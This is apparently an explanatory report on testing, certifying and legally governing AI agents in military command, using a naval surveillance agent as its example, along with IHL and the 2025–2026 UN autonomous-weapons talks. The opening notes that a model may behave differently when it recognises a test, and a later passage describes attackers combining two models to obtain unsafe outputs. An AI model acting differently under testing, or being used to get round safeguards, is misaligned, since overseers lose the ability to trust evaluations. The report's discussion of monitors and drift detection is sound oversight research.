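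Both the rule of three and the forecasting method assume that a model behaves the same way in service as in testing. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more testing of the same kind does not help. Thirty thousand failure-free hours would then put an upper limit on the model's failure rate in tests it recognises, but not in real operations.

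## What testing before deployment can establish

Good test results may not carry over to a real operation, and one reason is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Richard and colleagues, who devised the naval scenario, looked for other reasons by asking what established test methods assume about the system being tested. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO defence bodies, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and concluded that all eight hold less well for agents.

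### The step from test to sea

Suppose a navy claims that its agent will misidentify fewer than 1% of contacts in a certain strait, and in a test on 5,000 recorded contacts the agent misidentified 20, or 0.4%. The navy has a claim and some evidence, but its assurance case also needs an argument for why the error rate should stay below 1% in the third week of a deployment, when the agent's memory is full of notes and somebody has connected a new allied radar.

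Sampling error is a minor problem here, since the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 0.6%. Testing on another 5,000 recorded contacts would bring that limit closer to 0.4%, but the recordings would be no more representative of conditions in the third week at sea.

An assurance case without a claim leaves testers collecting data that inform no decision, and one without evidence gives the navy no basis for confidence. Richard and colleagues worry most about a case that has both but lacks a sound argument, because it looks complete. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly lists the unpredictability of AI outputs, their sensitivity to small changes in input and rapid changes to the systems among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests.

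The people who know where the argument is weak often do not decide whether to field the system. Testers produce the data and evaluators judge them against stated criteria, but an authority outside the test organisation usually makes the decision, and it also weighs cost, schedule and operational need. If that authority receives only the 0.4% figure, it cannot tell how much the figure depends on the recordings.

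### Behaviour that testers cannot list in advance

Testers have never been able to try everything, so they sample. They sort situations into groups that should produce the same kind of behaviour and test one or two from each. They also choose combinations of conditions that reduce the number of tests needed. Fifteen conditions with four settings each have about 1.07 billion combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings from any two conditions. This works if failures come from one or two conditions at a time, but according to Richard and colleagues, nobody has validated that assumption for agents.

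Sampling also requires testers to specify the relevant behaviour well enough to sort it. An agent's set of actions is open-ended because it combines its tools in new ways to reach a goal. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that assigns army units. It might propose moving a maintenance unit between two support areas or, an hour before the main attack, reassigning the unit that is screening it. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who samples that group might examine only the harmless one. The tester could split the group by whether a move exposes other troops, but would have to think of that danger first.

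Another assumption is that testers choose the inputs, but the naval agent seeks information for itself, which makes test results hard to interpret. Suppose testers want to know how fog affects the agent, and its accuracy falls from 98% in clear weather to 93% in fog. If the agent used airborne cameras on the clear days and acoustic sensors on the foggy ones, the fall could come from the fog, the acoustic data or a poor choice of sensor. Testers could separate these causes by dictating which sensors the agent uses, but the test would then leave out how the agent chooses sensors.

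Testers also assume that the system's connections stay fixed, but an agent can gain new tools, databases and partners after certification. For example, when an ally's agent joins a coalition network, it brings its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority. The certified list of connections is then out of date, both as a technical description and as a record of what each nation is responsible for.

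### How January's evidence ages by March

Repeated trials are informative if they are independent and the process being tested is stable, which the rule of three also assumes. Small variations accumulate during an agent's run, and memory that persists between runs can make one trial affect another. Two headquarters that give the same planning agent the same problem may therefore receive different plans, after different waits, even if neither has made a mistake. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, told testers in training slides that nobody can comprehensively predict an AI system's outputs over many iterations.

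Armed forces usually treat test evidence as valid until someone declares a change to the system, but persistent memory undermines that rule. Suppose testers certify the naval agent in January with an empty memory, and it goes to sea in March. During the first week, an allied radar sends several late reports, and the agent records that the radar is slow. In the second week, it stops querying the radar, so it does not detect that the ally has repaired the fault. By the third week, it is relying on one aircraft and its own earlier inferences to cover the eastern approach.

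Throughout this time, the configuration record correctly lists the certified model, software and connections. But January's error rate came from an agent that used a radar the current agent ignores. The navy could keep its evidence valid by freezing the agent's memory, but each new watch would then lose the context that makes the agent useful. Evidence about the Patriot battery at Dhahran went out of date in much the same way.

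The standard for judging the agent can also shift. Testers measure behaviour against an objective set at the start, but agents adjust their priorities as circumstances change. If the agent moves an aircraft from the south to the north, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the order to the aircraft is the same in both cases. Researchers have proposed several measures of whether an agent is keeping to its goal, but Richard and colleagues describe these as early and not standardised.

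### Sound parts that do not fit together

Engineers normally test components first and then focus on how they interact. This saves work if each component behaves much the same once installed and if engineers know how the parts affect one another. In ordinary software, a fixed specification governs what one part sends to the next. But agents that delegate to other agents often send instructions in everyday language that they write while running.

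Richard and colleagues give the example of a planning agent that delegates supply, strikes and surveillance to three specialist agents. Each specialist may return a plan that is sound on its own but assumes a different position for the same force. No test of a single specialist would reveal the conflict, because it arises only when the planning agent combines their plans. Human staff officers might once have caught it while negotiating with each other, but the planning agent has replaced that negotiation.

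Some experimental evidence suggests that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. In a 2024 study by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. Because a hostile user combined the models, the 43% figure is not an estimate of what would happen in a team that a navy designed. But the result does show that even when two components test well separately, those tests may reveal little about how safe they are together.

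Testing the whole team together is hard because every added agent multiplies the combinations to test, and random variation can hide the effect testers are looking for. Richard and colleagues report that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) examined ten recent designs for coordinating agents and found that in seven, the reported effect was smaller than the difference between runs of the same system.

The eighth assumption is that a person can supervise the system. Persistent memory, shifting priorities and delegation make it harder for an officer to predict what an agent will do, and experiments on human supervisors already give reasons to doubt this assumption. Richard and colleagues identify the problem but do not assess the remedies, explaining that this would require experiments with people and a baseline for the agent's normal performance. Nobody can judge whether an officer trusts an agent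 too much without knowing how often the agent is currently wrong.

### Ten claims a navy might support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole agent system behaves. They propose ten narrower claims that a navy might be able to support if the necessary methods mature. The table shows how these ten claims apply to the naval agent.

| Claim | What the navy would have to show |
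|---|---|
| Bounded mission | The agent is fit to keep the surface picture in one strait, using named sensors |
| Correct trajectories | Testers can recognise a dangerous sequence of steps even if the final picture is right |
| Enforceable limits | Software checks high-consequence orders against set rules before they take effect |
| Detection | A real change in behaviour stands out from the agent's normal variation |
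| Diagnosis | Engineers can trace the change to a memory, tool or message and judge whether it was justified |
| Correction | A corrected label reaches every copy that affects decisions, in time to matter |
| Composition | Testers have measured how the team differs from its members working alone, and which design choices cause this |
| Interfaces | Testers can observe and vary what the agents send each other |
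| Attribution and propagation | Testers can find where an error started and how far such errors spread |
| Emergence | Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team |

These claims are about what testers can find out. A navy could accurately measure how much its agent varies and then decide that it varies too much to use.

### A mission with edges

Limiting a mission makes testing more manageable because the navy has less to prove. This fits Wood and colleagues' argument that examining a system alone rarely shows whether its use is permissible, because the context and the limits on its use usually matter more. Richard and colleagues borrow their method from makers of self-driving cars, who specify the roads, speeds and weather a car is designed for and then sample test situations within those limits. A navy could similarly specify a strait, a season, a list of sensors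 and a maximum number of contacts.

The comparison with cars has a weakness, because an enemy will look for the limits of the agent's mission. Friendly forces also push equipment past its limits. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews found ways to use against moving vehicles. Aircrews who adapt a bomb take part in each attack and can see how well the new technique works, but officers who move an agent to a busier strait may not notice that its testing didn't cover the conditions there.

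### Checking the route and blocking bad steps

An agent can reach a correct answer by unacceptable means. For example, it might complete the naval picture by noon by leaving a convoy without air cover all morning. Testers who judge the whole trajectory look at which tools the agent used, in what order and with what side effects. They can also write rules for the sequence of actions, such as "no aircraft leaves a sector until another has arrived", and check them against the log regardless of how the agent words its messages. Such a rule works only if someone has defined "leaves" and "arrived".

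Testing a long-running agent mainly takes reviewers' time. An agent that makes a judgement every ten minutes makes 4,320 in a 30-day run. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need 144 hours to check that single run.

Language models can do this reviewing far more cheaply, but Richard and colleagues found that they have serious weaknesses as judges. In the first expert-labelled comparison of such judges, none did well on every type of task. Their verdicts can change when someone rewords the marking instructions without altering the meaning. In another study, changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised the false positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using these judges to explore results and choose which runs people should examine, but advise against relying on them for certification.

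Another method uses a separate program to check each action the agent proposes, at the point where the agent's output becomes a command, and block any action that breaks a rule. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically, before deployment, that the rules guarantee a certain property. The program then only has to compare each proposed action with the rules, which takes little time.

Software can check limits that people can state exactly. "Never leave a sector without an aircraft" is easy to check, but "respect the commander's political reasons for watching the south" is not, unless somebody turns those reasons into a list of sectors and times. The Department of Defense warns that a safety boundary with many dimensions is hard to define, and that the checking software itself needs testing.

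Some researchers propose weaker guarantees, in which an agent keeps to its limits with at least a stated probability. A constant daily risk adds up over a long run, so an agent with a 99% chance of complying each day has a 26% chance of at least one breach in 30 days.

### How much variation is normal

To recognise drift, testers first need to know how much the agent varies when nothing is wrong. They can run it many times on the same task, with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record the range of trajectories. Richard and colleagues treat this baseline as necessary for any claim about a team of agents, because without it testers cannot tell whether a difference comes from teamwork or chance.

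A useful baseline takes many runs. Suppose the agent keeps an acceptable picture in 80% of runs, and the navy wants to detect a fall to 70%. Testers need about 290 runs before the change and 290 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. If each run lasts three days, one agent would take 2.4 years for each set. Running many copies at once would be faster, but the test range would have to supply realistic sensors and crews for all of them. The average can also hide a local problem, such as a failure every time a particular ally's data arrive late.

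The navy can make a more direct comparison by keeping a frozen copy of the agent, exactly as testers certified it and with its original memory. From time to time, engineers give the copy a sample of the inputs that the agent at sea is receiving. If both run the same model and software, systematic differences in their behavior should come from what the agent at sea has accumulated in memory.

When the two agents disagree, the comparison does not show which is right. The agent at sea may classify a ship as a merchant because a lookout identified it yesterday, while the frozen copy marks it as unknown because it has no record of the lookout's report. Agreement proves little either, because both agents have any flaw that was present in January. The frozen copy also receives only the data that the other agent chose to collect. In the slow radar example, the frozen copy might have queried the radar,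 but the sample contains no radar report.

To find the cause of a change in the agent's behavior, testers can alter one part of its memory while holding everything else constant. If the agent resumes querying the allied radar after they delete the note about late reports, the note was probably responsible. This requires the system to record each note's source when it writes the note, and Richard and colleagues found signs that few deployed systems do. Testers can also replay a run with recorded answers from the agent's sensors and tools, which makes a failure easier to reproduce. A replay recreates only the recorded interactions, so it cannot substitute for the whole deployed system.

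Correction is harder to test than detection. An agent's memory can contain both an old label and its replacement, and the agent may be unable to tell which is authoritative. If other agents have already used the old label in summaries and plans, those must be corrected too. Engineers can restore an earlier version of the memory, but the agent then loses everything valid it has learned since.

### Faults planted between agents

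Engineers have long used fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults in a system to see how it copes. For a team of agents, testers plant a known error in a message from one agent to another and record whether the other agents notice it, ignore it or pass it on. The 14 types of failure that Cemri and colleagues identified in such teams can serve as a checklist.

Even a small team of agents needs many tests. If a planning agent exchanges messages with three specialists, there are six handovers, three in each direction. With 14 types of fault possible at each handover, testers have 84 single faults and 3,486 pairs of faults to test. They also test only for the kinds of error they know about. A checking agent at each handover can catch a message that is garbled or outside the permitted range, but it can miss a well-formed message that is false, such as one that identifies a missile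 craft as a merchant ship.

A hazard analysis can help testers decide where to plant the faults. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers draw a diagram of who controls what. For each control action, they ask what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time, or continued it for too long or stopped it too soon. Asking these questions about the order "send the aircraft north" would lead them to consider both the unwatched southern sector and the aircraft that stays away after finishing its task.

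The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas that gives some evidence for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network after it had passed its mandatory safety reviews but before its test flights. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between people and the autonomous system, and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The case does not show whether another review by equally skilled people would have found as much. STPA does not provide probabilities by itself, and its results depend heavily on who carries it out.

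Because a team can behave differently from its members, Richard and colleagues support reopening approval of the whole team whenever an agent joins, leaves or changes position in the structure. This could become very expensive for a system that calls in specialists as it needs them. With six optional specialists, there are 64 possible teams. A navy would probably have to approve a few of these in advance and prevent the system from forming the others, which would make the system less flexible.

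The claim about emergence has the least support. Testers can attack the whole team of agents to look for unexpected behavior, but they will find only what appears in the scenarios they try, and no developer has published a standard procedure for these tests. Researchers have also proposed scores that track changes in how agents coordinate, but nobody has validated the levels at which those scores should cause concern.

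### Approval with an expiry date

Some of the evidence for these claims can come only from using the agent in service. Richard and colleagues therefore argue that approval to field an agent should become a continuing decision. Evidence would expire under conditions set in advance, and a named person or body would be responsible for any uncertainty that testing could not remove.

Proposals for limited approval borrow from industries that already certify systems which change or wear out. Nuclear plants undergo periodic safety reviews, and American medical device regulators let manufacturers get a limited range of later changes approved in advance. A navy could approve its agent for 30 days in one strait. The approval might lapse early if a new ally connected to the system, if the supplier changed the model, or if the agent's decisions began to differ too often from those of a frozen copy. If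 nobody had tested the agent with the allied data link jammed, the approval would record this and name the officer who had accepted the risk.

The hardest part is deciding how large a change should trigger a new test. Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved issue. Suppose the navy checks ten measures of behaviour each day, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 95%. Officers would soon learn to ignore them. A less sensitive threshold would cause fewer interruptions but give slow drift more time to do harm.

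If approval expires in the middle of an operation, the commander can stop using the agent, restrict it to a smaller task or ask for an extension. An extension without new evidence would leave the navy still relying on January's tests in a changed situation. For the expiry date to be enforceable, the person responsible for the remaining uncertainty needs the authority to withdraw the agent, and the task group needs to have practised working without it.

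### How far to trust the review

Richard and colleagues compared descriptions of test methods with descriptions of agents and inferred, without running experiments, that agents weaken the eight assumptions. The inference is convincing for persistent memory, partly because separate experiments have shown that agents can inherit drift from an earlier history. But the review does not show how large the resulting error would be, so it does not help determine whether the naval agent's true error rate in its third week would be, for example, 0.5% or 5%.

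The study covers only public, Western documents. Secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and experienced testers often use informal methods that never reach an official manual. The authors found their interviewees through personal contacts, so the interviews are a weak check on whether such methods are common. Much of the research behind the proposed remedies is in recent preprints, and nobody has validated it in military command. The ten claims are better read as a research plan than as a checklist a navy could complete today.

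The omission of supervision matters most for commanders, who rely on supervision where tests leave doubt. The review does not specify what evidence would show that supervision works.

### American and British guidance

The US Department of Defense already includes several of the review's proposals in its guidebook on autonomous systems. It recommends assurance cases that record possible objections to each claim, and certifying a system one task at a time, much as people earn qualifications during training. It also expects future autonomous systems to need testing after acceptance, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare.

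This guidebook is advice, "not a directive", and it excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". Agent Network, which presents options to commanders, therefore seems to fall outside its scope. The naval agent is harder to classify because it sends aircraft to particular places, but does so through people and other systems. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems covers a wider range of software but leaves the testing of generative AI, including language models, to future editions. A command agent built on a language model could therefore fall outside the first guidebook and need testing guidance that the second does not yet include.

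The two documents also differ from the review on how test results go out of date. The Department of Defense describes test results as only a "snapshot" when a system can modify its own algorithm during deployment. The naval agent's algorithm stays the same while its memory grows. A tester who read the warning narrowly could decide that it did not apply, even though the agent's behaviour had changed in practice much as it would if the algorithm had been modified.

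Formal policy has more authority than either guidebook. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions of use. In January 2026 the secretary of war committed the department to "continuous test and evaluation" in the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026). That commitment addresses an obstacle described four months earlier in the guidebook on autonomous systems, which noted that existing policy did not always support continuous testing and that contracts might not provide for it.

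Continuous testing produces more recent evidence, but someone still has to argue that it applies to operations at sea. The Department of Defense's office for developmental testing accepts that comprehensive tests and fixed configurations are unrealistic for AI, and expects testers to interpret how far their results apply beyond the test conditions. According to the review, testers do not yet have reliable methods for doing this with agents.

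Britain's Ministry of Defence published a test and evaluation strategy in January 2026. Richard and colleagues take their definition of the field from this strategy, and it includes assuring that systems are safe and fit for purpose. They also draw on a 2025 report for the Alan Turing Institute by Knack and colleagues, who recommend "system cards" for defence AI. A system card documents the whole system, including models that interact, whereas developers usually publish a separate card for each model. A system card for the naval agent could list the memory, sensors and allied connections that a model card would leave out, and it would need a new entry whenever another ally joined.

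## What law and state policy require to be foreseen and controlled

Under international humanitarian law (IHL), the treaties and customary rules that make up the law of war, the legality of many attacks depends on what the people responsible expected to happen. Commanders who rely on test results are therefore making a legal judgement as well as a technical one. States agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about how much it requires a commander to foresee.

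### Rules that depend on foresight

*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists the rules that matter most for autonomous weapons. The treaty versions of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

- **Distinction.** Forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. They may not use a weapon that they cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.
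- **Proportionality.** Forces may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

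Article 36 of the same protocol applies long before any attack. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Proportionality depends on what a commander expects, so an attack that kills civilians is not automatically unlawful. If a frigate fires at a missile craft and hits a ferry that nobody could have known about, the captain may have complied with the rule. But the captain should have expected the ferry to be there if it crosses at that hour every day.

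The naval agent's choice of sensors affects what its commander can verify. The duty of precaution also requires "constant care" for civilians in military operations generally, not only in attacks, so the commander cannot treat the choice of sensors as legally irrelevant.

### What a commander must be able to foresee

Bruun and colleagues find broad agreement that the people legally responsible for an autonomous weapon must be able to reasonably foresee and limit its behaviour and effects. This requires some knowledge of how the weapon works and how it will interact with its surroundings. States also seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to support and carry out their legal judgements, within limits. For example, people cannot transfer accountability to a machine, and some rules require judgements about context that technical indicators cannot capture.

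States and lawyers differ on how specific a "specific military objective" must be. Some accept a class of targets, such as enemy air-defence radars, while others say an autonomous weapon needs one particular target. Under the second reading, a commander could not lawfully send a Harpy to search a wide area for any radar that matched its target profile, however well the seeker worked.

Most states accept that a commander who cannot reasonably predict a weapon's effects will struggle to obey the law, but several argue that the difficulty depends on where and how the commander uses the weapon. A drone that sometimes mistakes lorries for tanks would be a grave danger on a motorway but much less dangerous in a desert that civilians have left.

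It is also unsettled whether foreseeability depends on what users actually knew or on what a diligent armed force would have found out. The Patriot crew at Dhahran could not have foreseen the failure caused by the clock error from what they knew, but a diligent armed force could have foreseen it two weeks earlier, when the Army received the Israeli data. An agent whose memory grows creates the same gap between what its operators know and what they could learn from its logs.

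The study drew on states' proposals and a workshop of 27 legal experts, so it is better evidence of where opinions differ than of how many states hold each view. It mainly recommends that states work through specific scenarios, because many of the answers depend on context.

### One approval for several days of attacks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes and helps develop the law of war. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, reissued in March 2026, treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. On this reading, a person who activates a weapon that will search for targets over three days must assess, at that moment, all the strikes it could make during those days and across the whole area of operation.

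If each strike is treated as a separate attack, a commander cannot use the military value of other strikes to justify the civilian deaths one strike causes. Suppose a drone will probably destroy four radars in empty country and a fifth beside a clinic, where the commander expects ten civilian deaths. If the whole flight were one attack, the commander could weigh those deaths against the value of all five radars. On the ICRC's view, the ten deaths must be proportionate to the value of the fifth radar alone.

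The ICRC acknowledges that others hold different views of when an attack starts and ends. It argues that an attack starts at activation because IHL requires people to make the assessment, and activation is their last chance to do so if the weapon then acts alone. It also cites the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

How long such an assessment stays valid depends on how quickly the situation changes. Suppose a commander activates a weapon in a patch of sea with no civilian vessels, and each hour there is a 2% chance that one enters. The table shows the chance that at least one enters before the weapon stops, both for this patch and for an area of ten such patches, each with the same independent risk.

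| Duration | One patch of sea | Ten patches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4% | 33% |
| 12 hours | 22% | 91% |
| 72 hours | 77% | Nearly 100% |

A vessel that enters the area will not necessarily be hit, but the commander's belief that the area is empty will be wrong. Limits on duration and area work together, since a two-hour limit achieves much less if the weapon can range over ten times as much sea.

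The military advantage of a strike can also change. A bridge that enemy reserves need on Monday may be worth little on Wednesday, after the reserves have crossed. A strike on Wednesday could be disproportionate even if the number of civilians nearby had not changed.

One approval can therefore cover an attack days later only if everything that matters to the judgement is likely to stay within the range the commander considered. That is plausible for a weapon that attacks only warships in waters closed to other traffic, but much less plausible in a busy strait. Renewing the approval every 12 hours would limit how long the weapon operated on a false assumption, but only if the commander had new information each time and could still stop the weapon.

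### The ICRC's proposed limits

The ICRC wants a new treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It regards their use as "tantamount to blind firing". It is particularly concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation, because the weapon would then function differently from how it did when the user assessed it.

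The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. A person's legal status can change in seconds, for example when a soldier is wounded or surrenders, and the ICRC doubts that any general target profile can account for such changes.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of operation. Users could activate them only where no civilians or civilian objects were present, and would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. Targets would have to be military "by nature", such as warships and radars, because these are likely to remain lawful targets between activation and strike. A fishing boat that reports ship movements to the enemy can be a lawful target while it does so, but it may have gone back to fishing before the weapon reaches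 it.

These limits resemble much of current practice. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. Most operate where civilians are absent or excluded, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC is concerned that swarms, AI targeting and a wider choice of targets are eroding these restraints.

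The paper is less convincing on swarms. It argues that a commander could hardly anticipate a complex swarm's effects because people can describe its performance only with probability distributions. But gunners also use a probability distribution to describe where unguided shells will land, and the law does not ban artillery for that reason. A commander needs a measured distribution that is narrow enough for the place of use. The lack of such a measurement is a stronger objection to a learning swarm than the use of probabilities.

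The ICRC paper excludes computer tools that help people make decisions, so its proposed limits would not apply to Lavender, Agent Network or the naval agent as long as people decide on each strike.

### The UN draft of December 2025

Since 2024 a UN group of governmental experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for weapons such as blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a decision.

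The group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers much of the same ground as the ICRC's proposals.

| Subject | ICRC, March 2026 | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | Ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain | Ban use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires in the circumstances |
| Scale | Limit target types, duration, area and scale | States should ensure control, including by limiting target types, duration, area and number of engagements |
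| Learning | Weapons that learn after activation are likely to be indiscriminate by nature | The system should be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time learning |
| Stopping | Supervision, timely intervention and deactivation, with self-destruction where necessary | Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction |
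| People as targets | Ban weapons that target people | No such ban, but states should restrict use to military objects within a defined perimeter |

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be foreseen, while the UN draft would ban only some uses of them. A weapon that behaves erratically in towns might still have foreseeable effects in an empty stretch of ocean, and the UN draft would allow a commander to use it there. This approach fits how IHL judges most attacks, but it leaves more to the commander's judgement at activation.

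The limit on engagements addresses Scharre's concern about damage potential. A weapon restricted to two engagements can make the same mistake at most twice, even if its supervisors learn of it too late. The limit reduces the harm errors can cause but does not make them less likely.

Because of the "and/or" in the draft's provision on stopping, a munition that destroys itself after two hours would satisfy it even if nobody could stop the munition during that time. That may be acceptable for a short flight in a closed area, but self-destruction is not a workable safeguard for software that a task group needs for navigation and defence.

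The clause on learning also covers less than it seems to. When the naval agent stops querying the slow allied radar, only its memory has changed. Even if the draft applied to such an agent, a lawyer could argue that the agent had not changed its mission parameters, even though it now had worse information.

### One review for a system that changes

Under the December draft, states should review later development or modification of a weapon if it significantly changes the weapon's anticipated effects or how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This would extend the idea behind Article 36, which refers to new weapons, to weapons already in service.

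States disagreed about that extension of legal reviews when the group met in Geneva in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Pakistan supported it and said it mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Russia wanted to delete it, arguing that the ordinary understanding of a legal review already covered such changes. The United Arab Emirates supported a threshold of substantial impact so that minor changes would not trigger a review.

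The American delegation proposed either deleting the clause or narrowing it to changes that could make every use unlawful or substantially alter the circumstances in which use was lawful. That test has a sound legal basis, because the review is meant to establish when a weapon may be used lawfully. But someone has to assess a change before knowing whether it meets the test. If a supplier's update makes an agent better at recognising warships but worse at recognising ferries, nobody will know that the update matters legally until testers have checked how well the agent recognises ferries.

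None of these versions deals clearly with drift, because "modification" suggests that a person has altered the system. Since the December draft refers to anticipated effects, a government could read it broadly and reopen the review whenever those effects changed. It could equally conclude that it had modified nothing and so did not need to reopen the review. When a system changes in use, one review is enough only if the reviewers examined the range of changes that could occur and someone checks that the system stays within that range.

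Integration makes it harder to identify what the reviewers should examine. In September 2026, the UN group adopted a definition that describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published by EJIL: Talk!, the international lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the new wording could cover much looser networks.

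Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Under the older approach, the station would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second system may validate it and a third may strike it, and these roles can change with circumstances. Under the new definition, it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination of systems will amount to an autonomous weapon.

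A sensor merely capable of contributing to such a strike might then need its own legal review. EJIL: Talk! leaves open whether states intended this. The naval agent could move in and out of the definition from day to day, depending on whether its picture feeds an automatic missile battery or an officer approves each shot.

### What changed by September 2026

The draft remained unsettled, as its changing treatment of predictability shows. Article 36 (2025), a campaign group named after the review provision, listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability among the elements of an early version. The December 2025 draft omitted all four terms, but the chair had restored them by the September session.

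Pakistan's delegate gave the clearest defence of requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The delegate argued that people can judge in advance whether a weapon will comply with the law only if its behaviour is predictable, and that this judgement is of little use unless the weapon reliably behaves as predicted. Investigators later need traceability and explainability to establish who was responsible.

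Russia objected that the terms had no agreed meaning. The United States said IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, and wanted to tie any such wording to the existing rules on attacks. Turkey objected to removing the word "adequately" because it thought absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for any complex system. Turkey's point is fair, but the word would do little to clarify the standard unless states also agreed on how to measure adequacy.

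On 3 September the chair kept this paragraph and added explanations of the disputed terms, according to a United Nations transcript. In a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026), the lawyer Rain Liivoja writes that the group repeatedly considered requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable" but failed to agree on it. Liivoja adds that national policies on military AI largely avoid the term.

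Other changes narrowed the text:

- The chair deleted the paragraph that told states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that they could not use lawfully. Turkey had objected that it would create a new obligation. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.
- The draft apparently stopped mentioning the number of engagements, since one participant asked the group to retain the original wording that included it.
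- The United States opposed the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, which it considered a new prohibition. The paragraph seems to have survived in softer form, because Turkey listed it on the last day among those expressed as "must".

The chair also recorded, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, that the group understood its definition to depend on a system's capability, not its purpose. The definition includes a system that chooses for itself within a class of targets. The chair distinguished such a class from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular enemy formation that the personnel have identified themselves. The drone at Zaporizhzhia shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Its operators had arguably determined a specific group if they chose the propane tanks at one petrol station, but had only set a class if they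 told it to find such tanks wherever it could.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later told a United Nations meeting. Le Poidevin (2026) had reported that day in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that opposition from the two countries might prevent an agreement.

Reactions differed on how much was lost in the compromise. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, says that wording on human control and protection was dropped. At least some references to control remained, since Turkey stated for the record that they should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report does not reflect all the progress made but is a sufficient basis for negotiating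 a treaty.

### The review conference of November 2026

The member states of the CCW then had to decide what to do with this text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft of a protocol that would bind the states that joined it (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Later in October, Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, also leading to a "draft protocol" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

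The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that states instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will not decide whether it should be binding until the group has drafted it. This plan keeps Schialer's timetable but drops the commitment to a protocol.

The United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL governs autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it said humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defence interests. Supporters of a treaty replied that states did not write the existing law with automated targeting decisions in mind.

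The existing rules apply, as Russia says, but states interpret them differently on the points that matter for a long-running weapon, such as whether a class of targets is specific enough and how far ahead a commander may make the assessment. A treaty could settle these points with a limit in hours or square kilometres, which the general rules do not provide. It would achieve less if the states with the most advanced weapons did not join.

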